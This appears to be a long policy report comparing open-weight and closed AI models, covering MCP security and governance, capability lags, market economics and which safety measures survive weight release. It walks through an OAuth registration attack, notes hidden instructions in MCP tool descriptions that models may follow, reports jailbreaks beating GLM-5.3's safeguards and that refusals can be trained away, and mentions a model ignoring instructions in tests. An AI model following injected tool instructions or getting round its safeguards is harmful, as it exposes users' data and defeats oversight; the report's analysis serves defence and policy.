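The first version of MCP did not require servers to check who was connecting. Anthropic had designed it mainly for programs on a single computer, where that was a reasonable choice, but people began using it across the internet. TCP/IP similarly spread beyond the small community its designers trusted.

In March 2025 the maintainers added OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act on a person's account with another without learning the password. An application has to register with a server before it can ask for access, and it gives a return address to which the server will send a one-time code. So that any application could connect to any server, MCP recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which applications register themselves automatically. If a server accepts any return address, an attacker can abuse it:

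1. The attacker registers a fake application and gives a return address on the attacker's own website.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the server's genuine approval page.
3. The victim approves the request, and the server sends the code to the attacker's website.
4. The attacker exchanges the code for access to the victim's account.

Bucknall and colleagues cite a finding that 96.6% of tested servers had a flaw in automatic registration. The figure comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found 7,973 live servers, of which 2,428 used OAuth and 1,118 advertised automatic registration. They could fully test only 119 of those 1,118, and 115 had the flaw. The servers they had to leave out included those behind strict company access controls, which may be better protected. The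 figure therefore applies to servers that offer automatic registration to the public, and we can't assume it applies to the rest.

MCP is not unusually bad by the standards of OAuth either. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers had left at least one known threat unaddressed. Their own most worrying finding may be that about 41% of the live servers let anyone use their tools without identifying themselves. Most of those the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

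Backward compatibility has already slowed the repair. In November 2025 the maintainers began recommending a safer method, in which an application identifies itself through a document on a website its developer controls, but they kept automatic registration as a fallback for existing software. They formally deprecated automatic registration in July 2026, but it still works, and under their own policy they normally can't remove it before July 2027. Server operators can protect themselves sooner by rejecting unfamiliar return addresses.

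Another dispute concerned how applications start MCP servers on a user's own computer. In April 2026 OX Security pointed out that the official software development kits pass a command from a settings file to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can alter the file can therefore run any program. One proposed remedy was to start only verified servers, but this would have stopped every existing local server from launching until its author supplied the required documents. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the settings are trustworthy and that application developers are responsible for protecting them. Berkeley's programmers had made a similar assumption about network addresses.

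Better identity checks would not solve some of the most serious problems. A malicious server can hide instructions in the description of a tool, and the model may follow them. One unofficial server for sending email worked properly for fifteen versions, then began secretly copying users' messages to an outsider. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers do not yet have dependable defences against attacks that manipulate the model. MCP is worse off in this respect than the internet was, because the internet's engineers usually had a technical solution long before people adopted it.

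For problems that have solutions, they suggest copying what worked for HTTPS: free scanning tools, warnings when an agent connects to an unverified server, and requirements from governments or large customers. They say they have shown only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, not that it already has one. The July 2026 release is a hopeful sign because the maintainers were still willing to break existing software to improve the design.

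### Eight companies and two maintainers

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. In October 2026 the foundation announced that it had 305 members, including Mozilla and the US standards institute NIST (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Most members have little formal power. The charter limits "platinum" membership to eight, and those places are held by Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

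Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The next tier shares one board seat, and the lower tiers, which include NIST and Mozilla, have none. For the foundation's first three years, the three companies that contributed its original projects, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, can each veto changes to the charter. MCP also has its own leadership, headed by two lead maintainers appointed for life. Only they may propose changes to the project's governance.

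Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with the IETF, where ten randomly chosen participants select many of the leaders, and any twenty eligible participants can start a process to remove one. They acknowledge that the IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest, because large companies pay employees to take part, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts in the 2010s.

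Comparing a two-year-old project with a forty-year-old institution is also somewhat unfair, since TCP/IP's designers answered to one military agency in the 1970s. The paper's comparison with other parts of the Linux Foundation is more informative. One body there oversees PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI, and another oversees widely used cloud software. Neither caps the number of top-tier members, and both give lower tiers more seats.

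The paper does not accuse anyone of abusing these powers or assess whether the results have been good. It also concedes that concentrated leadership might help security, which fits the internet's experience that repairs went fastest when one organisation could act for many. The danger is that the same few people could favour their employers' models, or neglect a protection their employers dislike, and other users could not remove them. Those users could write a rival protocol, but most of the companies whose support it would need already back MCP.

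### Open connections between closed models

Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to give away protocols because they don't sell them. Every new MCP server makes Claude and ChatGPT more useful. Companies are more willing to build servers that work with both, so a protocol that only Claude could use would have attracted fewer tools. Giving away Claude's weights, by contrast, would let other companies sell the same product without paying to train it.

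The October 2026 donations followed this pattern. Deutscher reports that Anthropic donated a standard format for the instructions and examples that help an agent do a particular job, while Alibaba and Hugging Face donated tools for the simulated environments where developers train agents. None of the donations obliged Anthropic or OpenAI to release a model.

Open protocols could become the standard while the models that use them stay closed. O'Reilly argues that open access to tools and data makes the market more competitive "regardless of whether open or closed weights sit underneath". Open-weight models also benefit, since they can be connected to the same tools Claude uses without a separate agreement with each supplier.

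The arrangement already allows some of the permissionless innovation that made the internet useful. In December 2024 someone published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar, which extended what closed models could do without requiring access to their weights. Stein points out that Anthropic did not add its own calendar connection to Claude until the following April, and OpenAI did not add one to ChatGPT until August.

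## Are open-weight models winning so far?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months and earn a small share of the industry's revenue, but they fill most of the top places in one of the few public rankings of AI use. The evidence is strongest on capability, though even there the results depend heavily on who is measuring.

### How many months behind?

The simplest way to measure a capability lag is to take an open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, a combined score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's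 Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag drops when a strong open-weight model appears and then climbs until the next one, so release-day figures understate how far behind open models usually are. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. The initial lag would be 52 days if measured on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model.

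The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model then available with earlier closed leaders on an index built from many benchmarks. The average lag was four months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It then applied a generous rule, counting an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag rises to six months.

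The choice of tests matters even more. Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on both public and unpublished tests. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, whereas the results DeepSeek chose to publish suggested about two months.

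CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results, assuming that a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals a task's difficulty. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)).

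The gap varied widely by subject. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had an obvious stake in a comparison between American and Chinese models, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

Amazon (2026) found a similar pattern when it introduced Ergo. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo both beat Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5. On tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of Ergo's training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon had an incentive to make Ergo look good, so its report of a 20-point deficit is fairly persuasive. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on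 public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

| Estimate | Period | Open-weight models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Best overall | 3 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Best American | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Trend in length of tasks | 4.4 months |
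| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cybersecurity. A business choosing a model for routine work may care about the three-month figure, but the longer lags are better evidence of how open models handle unfamiliar problems.

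### Will the gap close in eleven months?

Mozilla's estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla found that the closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months and that open models were 4.4 months behind. Closed models could therefore handle tasks

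2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

times as long. If a closed model can do a twelve-hour task, the best open model can do one of about seven hours.

Mozilla also found that the open models' horizon doubled faster, every 3.9 months compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075, of a doubling on closed models each month. They are 0.8 of a doubling behind, so they would catch up after 0.8 / 0.075, or about 11 months, and then move ahead.

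This forecast is very sensitive to the doubling time. Open models would take 20 months to catch up if their horizon doubled every 4.5 months instead of every 3.9, and nearly four years if it doubled every 5 months. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. The closed model it cites is Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026 and has a horizon of about twelve hours. Developers had released several stronger closed models by September.

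A similar forecast has already failed. In mid-2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended a trend in the lag and predicted that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. The lag hasn't followed a straight line in the past either. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that it has ranged from 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, to 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind.

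The gap between open and closed models can reopen quickly, as it did after the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro. At launch, the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other general measure, the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Opus 5.5, at 58. Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no open-weight model had come so close before. Six weeks later, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The most likely reason for the wider gap is the release of new closed models, although Artificial Analysis also occasionally changes the tests in this index.

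All these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released. Epoch says leading closed developers sometimes keep their most capable models private for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 running internally two months before it went on sale, Kimi was five months behind the best existing model, not three. Moonshot has unreleased models too, but a company that sells access to its best model mainly for revenue may hold it back longer, and for different reasons, than a company that needs attention. The public lag is the relevant one for customers, but it probably understates how far open developers are behind in research.

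### Counting users

OpenRouter lets developers reach many companies' models through a single interface. Mozilla reports that eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. It also reports that DeepSeek became the most requested developer on 3 August, replacing Google, which had held first place for 51 weeks.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. Many use it to try several models or find the cheapest. The rankings leave out people who subscribe to ChatGPT and companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. They also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, so the bias is not entirely in one direction.

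The rankings count tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and some models use more of them to do the same job. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy study, reports that Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens on a set of tests, while the median model used 63 million. A model that uses more tokens for the same work would rank higher even if nobody preferred it.

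The research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers for Mozilla in May 2026 (Carey 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Of those using AI models, 79% used open ones, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to end up in a working product rather than an experiment.

Mozilla blames the shortage of good tools for running open models, and the survey partly supports this view. Only 17% of respondents complained that open models performed badly, while 27% mentioned the cost of hardware and computing, 26% security or compliance, and 24% maintenance. Mozilla also found that larger companies were no better at getting open models into production, which suggests that money alone does not solve the problem. These complaints are mostly about work, such as keeping servers running, that the provider of a closed model does for its customers.

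### Usage without revenue

Open models account for roughly a third of AI usage but only 4% of revenue, according to the first edition of Mozilla's report, published in July 2026. If both figures cover the same market, closed models earn about twelve times as much per unit of use. That ratio is only a rough guide, because much of Mozilla's usage data comes from OpenRouter and may not cover the same market as the revenue figure.

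One would still expect a large difference. Once the weights are public, any hosting company can offer the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of renting the chips. The developer may receive nothing from a rival host or from a company that runs its own copy.

The price advantage of the strongest open models has also shrunk. Taboga's figures for a million output tokens, which usually make up most of the bill, show the change:

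| Release | Open-weight model | Closed competitors |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1: $2.19 | OpenAI o1-preview: $60 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3: $15 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $30; Claude Fable 5: $50 |

Kimi K3 also used many tokens, which reduced the saving further. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost 29% less with Kimi K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi ran at less than half the speed. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, launched in October at $10, the same price as the closed GPT-6.1 Sol. In August, DeepSeek had raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first list-price increase for an open model.

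Cheap open-weight models are still available. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, cost less than a third as much to run as Kimi K3 on the same tests. But the very large discount that made DeepSeek R1 famous is no longer typical of the best open-weight models.

### What investors expected

Share and bond prices are another way to judge who stands to gain from open models, because investors lose money when they guess wrong. Two studies have looked at how these prices moved around new model releases.

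An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of leading models, nearly all of them closed. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added open-weight models, covering 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points for the typical closed model and rose by about the same amount for the typical open one, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

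Because some releases came close together, Björkegren also estimated the change in yields for each day while allowing for overlaps and the general trend. The difference between open and closed releases remained, and it was not explained by the model's performance, its distance from the frontier or whether its developer was Chinese. The rise around open releases was less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some tests he could not clearly distinguish the rise from the trend.

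It is hard to know what the bond market was reacting to. In standard theory, people save less if they expect to be much richer or expect a catastrophe, and this raises long-term interest rates. Open releases might therefore have made investors expect faster growth or greater danger. Investors might also have expected many firms to borrow money for their own computers. All these explanations depend on release dates not coinciding with other news that moves bonds, and with 47 releases, a few coincidences could affect the result.

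Taboga compared share prices around the releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. The American market as a whole fell by the same amount both times, but different companies had the largest losses.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
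| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, which made investors worry that the world would need fewer chips, but Kimi K3 gave investors no such reason to worry. Zhipu and MiniMax, whose shares fell furthest, were also Chinese developers of open-weight models. Until Kimi K3 appeared, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open model on Artificial Analysis's index.

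Taboga argues that open-weight models shift profits within the industry without eliminating them. Companies with cloud services, large customer bases or popular products can survive when a rival gives away a comparable model, while those that sell little besides a model are in trouble. Alibaba's small loss fits that account. But both periods overlapped with earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga did not try to separate these influences and treats the figures as descriptive.

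### Why pay for a model and give it away?

Companies that release weights expect to gain in different ways. Nvidia hopes to sell more chips, and Amazon more computing. Amazon says in its announcement of Ergo that customers want control over their AI. That is plausible, but customers can also rent the model through Amazon's cloud. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a fast version on Amazon's own chips produces 2,200 tokens per second, compared with just over 400 for the standard service. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), thought it unclear how easily customers could run Ergo elsewhere at first. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can profit whether its customers choose open or closed models.

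Within days of unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had too few computers to meet demand. Krywko (2026) points out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights let other organisations supply the missing capacity. This spread Kimi much further than Moonshot could have managed alone, though some of the business went to those organisations. Moonshot was also reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and a widely used model helps to attract investors.

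Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving a model away. But it can change its mind, as it did in April 2026 when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. By December it had returned to open weights with a version called Muse Spark Open, but this release was well behind the best open-weight models. In Amazon's comparison on its own private tasks, Muse Spark Open scored 28.1, less than half of Ergo's score.

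These motives could last for years, but they depend on each company's circumstances. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert thinks the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. He expects them to do well in repetitive office and software tasks, where a small, efficient model is good enough and low cost matters most.

### Licences that charge

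Companies that depend on their models for income have started looking for ways to charge for them. In September 2026, TMTPost's article *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free") reported that Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax were turning their open-source licences into a way to charge customers abroad.

DeepSeek R1 came with a licence that allowed almost any use. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page shows a licence written for that model, and Amazon wrote its own for Ergo. A custom licence may not be strict, but a company's lawyers have to read it, whereas they already know the standard open-source licences. The trend isn't entirely new. Moonshot's first Kimi K2, in 2025, required very large commercial users to display the model's name, and Meta's Llama licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission.

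Hosting companies are easy to identify and have reputations to protect, so developers can charge them. Enforcing a licence against everyone else is much harder. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that people in China used a Meta model for military purposes although its licence forbade this. A licence can therefore bring in money from large businesses without giving the developer much control over who uses the model.

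Stricter licence terms also weaken the assurance that nobody can raise the price later. That assurance may have helped TCP/IP compete with Novell's IPX. A business that builds on Kimi K3.1 Pro has to consider what the licence for the next version will cost.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, makes it cheaper to catch up with a stronger model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers can include worked solutions and the steps an agent takes to finish a task. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights, and it can skip much of the expensive trial and error that produced the answers.

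DeepSeek used the method openly in January 2025, when it trained small versions of Qwen and Llama on R1's answers and released them. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which its terms of service prohibit. A closed company has to show customers the answers it sells, but it can hide the model's reasoning, look for suspicious accounts and limit how much customers can ask.

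Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation. Taboga considers its cost and effectiveness unresolved, and sees it as the main uncertainty over whether closed companies' private data will protect them. If distillation is important, it helps to explain why open models stay within a few months of closed ones without passing them. It would also make open models less likely to catch up within eleven months, because they can't learn from answers that closed models haven't yet given. If a company kept its best model entirely private, rivals would have nothing to copy, so open models could fall further behind the best closed model while staying just as close to the best public one.

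### Is there any sign of lock-in?

The AI market has not reached the point Arthur described, where newcomers choose the leader even when they prefer another product. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey use both open and closed models. Google lost its nearly year-long lead on OpenRouter, and investors cut Zhipu's valuation by a third within days of a better open model's release. Björkegren cites research by Demirer and colleagues on one marketplace, where the shares of open and closed models rose and fell with their relative prices and capabilities. Customers would respond much less to these changes if they were locked in.

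Chinese models could therefore quickly lose their large share on OpenRouter if someone offered a better or cheaper alternative, or if American policy made them harder to use. Closed models could lose their lead in revenue just as quickly wherever customers buy only answers through an API. But many customers buy more than that. A company may have connected a closed model to its office software, negotiated guarantees about its data and trained its staff, and moving all of that is harder than changing the name of a model in a program.

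User feedback could eventually create a stronger effect, and closed providers can collect it more easily. Lambert thinks they may use it to train their models continuously and pull ahead of open ones in some areas. If that works well, each new customer would make the product slightly better for the next, which is the kind of advantage that produces lock-in in Arthur's model.

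## Which safety measures survive once a model's weights are public?

A company that catches someone using its closed model to break into hospital computer systems can close the account. If the attacker runs an open model on their own computers, the company that released it can do nothing about that copy, even if the model has few paying customers. Once a model's weights are public, a safety measure has to work inside the model or protect what attackers target.

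| Measure | Where it acts | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests, closing accounts | Provider's servers | Works only where a hosting company chooses to do it |
| Patching the model | Provider's servers | Users can install the new version or keep the old one |
| Withdrawing the model | Provider's servers | Impossible |
| Training the model to refuse | Weights | Comes with every copy, but users can remove it |
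| Filtering the training data | Weights | Largely holds, though users can supply what is missing |
| Testing before release | Decision to release | Too late to stop the release, but can inform the next one |
| Staged release | Timing of the release | Ends, but flaws that defenders have repaired stay repaired |
| Strengthening the targets | Potential victims | Holds against any model, open or closed |

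### What a provider can see and stop

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes provider-side controls in use between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used Claude to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security software detected it. Anthropic disrupted the operation, strengthened its safeguards and shared its findings with the authorities. If the group had used a downloaded model, the developer would have had no requests to examine.

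These controls often worked only after the damage was done. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters group broke into a software company and took the data of about 200 of its customers. In another case, an attacker stole an API key, the password a program uses to reach a model, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, with requests that would have seemed to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stricter safeguards, but it can count only the misuse it detects.

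Some control remains after a model's weights are released, because many people rent open-weight models from hosting companies, which can screen requests. But people who want to avoid screening can run the model themselves. In the essay *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn estimates that anyone with some savings could run GLM-5.3-flash, a version of one of the most capable open-weight models, day and night.

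### What refusals are worth

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals. Tests that leave the refusals in place therefore give only a lower bound on what a determined user could get from the model.

Some open-weight models refuse very little even before anyone alters them. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), US government testers gave the Chinese model 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, and it refused most of them. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not intend), even over as many as 300 turns. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI also reported that the model refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology.

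The wording of the tasks probably explains why GLM-5.2 refused some and not others. Security engineers build exploits to prove that a flaw is real, so a model that refused all such work would be useless to them. A closed provider can resolve this by checking who the customer is, but the weights alone provide no way to do that.

Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3, a stronger model than its GLM-5.2, in the late summer of 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison. It is also not quite like for like, because Claude's protection presumably includes checks on Anthropic's servers,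 which no developer can put in a download.

### Knowledge that a model never had

Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before the model can learn it, so the protection doesn't depend on a refusal that a malicious user could undo. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filtering increased the computing required by less than 1%.

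The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions that stood in for knowledge of biological weapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject, over ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so someone with a search tool could supply part of what was missing. They were also small. A model as large as GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, might work out some of the missing facts from related ones. Anthropic reported a smaller effect in August 2025. Filtering out material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons reduced a model's score on harmful questions by about a third, relative to chance.

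Filtering suits subjects in which the danger comes from particular facts. It is harder to apply to hacking because hacking requires much the same knowledge as ordinary programming. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 may be an accidental example of filtering that limited a model's hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model is weaker at hacking than at other tasks because Moonshot trained it partly on Claude's answers. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so there would have been few such answers to copy. This explanation depends on an American official's allegation of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

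A developer can also fill such a gap without documents. Zhipu improved GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Filtering therefore protects the public only when the developer wants to keep the ability out of the model.

### Testing the worst version before release

Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a developer needs to know beforehand what a skilled, hostile user could do with the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested this by training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as Eric Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). These versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk.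 In biology, they were at most slightly more capable than open-weight models already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Comparing a model with what is already available is a much better test than asking the finished model whether it will misbehave, but each release raises the baseline for the next. A series of developers could each correctly conclude that their model added little risk, while the total risk grew a great deal.

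A test can also miss abilities that appear later. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. When GPT-5.3 Codex could use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of the tasks it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If better tools or cheaper computing make a model more dangerous a year after its weights are published, the developer can't take them back.

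### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

Most recent government testing concerns hacking, where open-weight models tend to trail the frontier by somewhat more than the four months Epoch AI found on general benchmarks. The most careful estimate comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in July 2026.

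The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The institute also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

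UK AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level. UK AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

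CAISI likewise placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. Later in July the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot published the weights. Their main measure was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards taking over the machine. The table combines figures from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's account of it.

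| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into a full takeover | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress in the network attack | Step 11 of 32 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not interfere with the test. The American models had some of theirs switched off, so their scores reflect more capability than an ordinary customer could get from them.

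None of the models in UK AISI's July study matched Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April 2026 that was far better at hacking than its predecessors. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. UK AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would make the same jump, but GLM-5.3 soon came close. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, summarises Anthropic's results:

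- On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56.
- On a set of 100 tasks involving other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.
- An Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

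Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but others have also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, and that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

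GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview about five months later, but Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind closed models on its combined index of hacking skills. Both estimates can be right if GLM-5.3, which Zhipu trained to find flaws, is better at building exploits than at the other skills in the index.

### Two weeks' delay in Beijing

Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after it announced the model in August 2026. Until then, only selected security partners could use it, under controlled conditions, while Zhipu tested and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a release of weights. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing larger and larger versions over nine months.

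A staged release gives defenders a chance to use the model before attackers can. Zhipu said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in Linux, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. During the delay, it also watched how its partners used the model.

But many organisations need much longer than two weeks to install a repair. Zhipu had also said that it was screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Of these measures, only the training could remain in the downloaded model. Zhipu acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used them.

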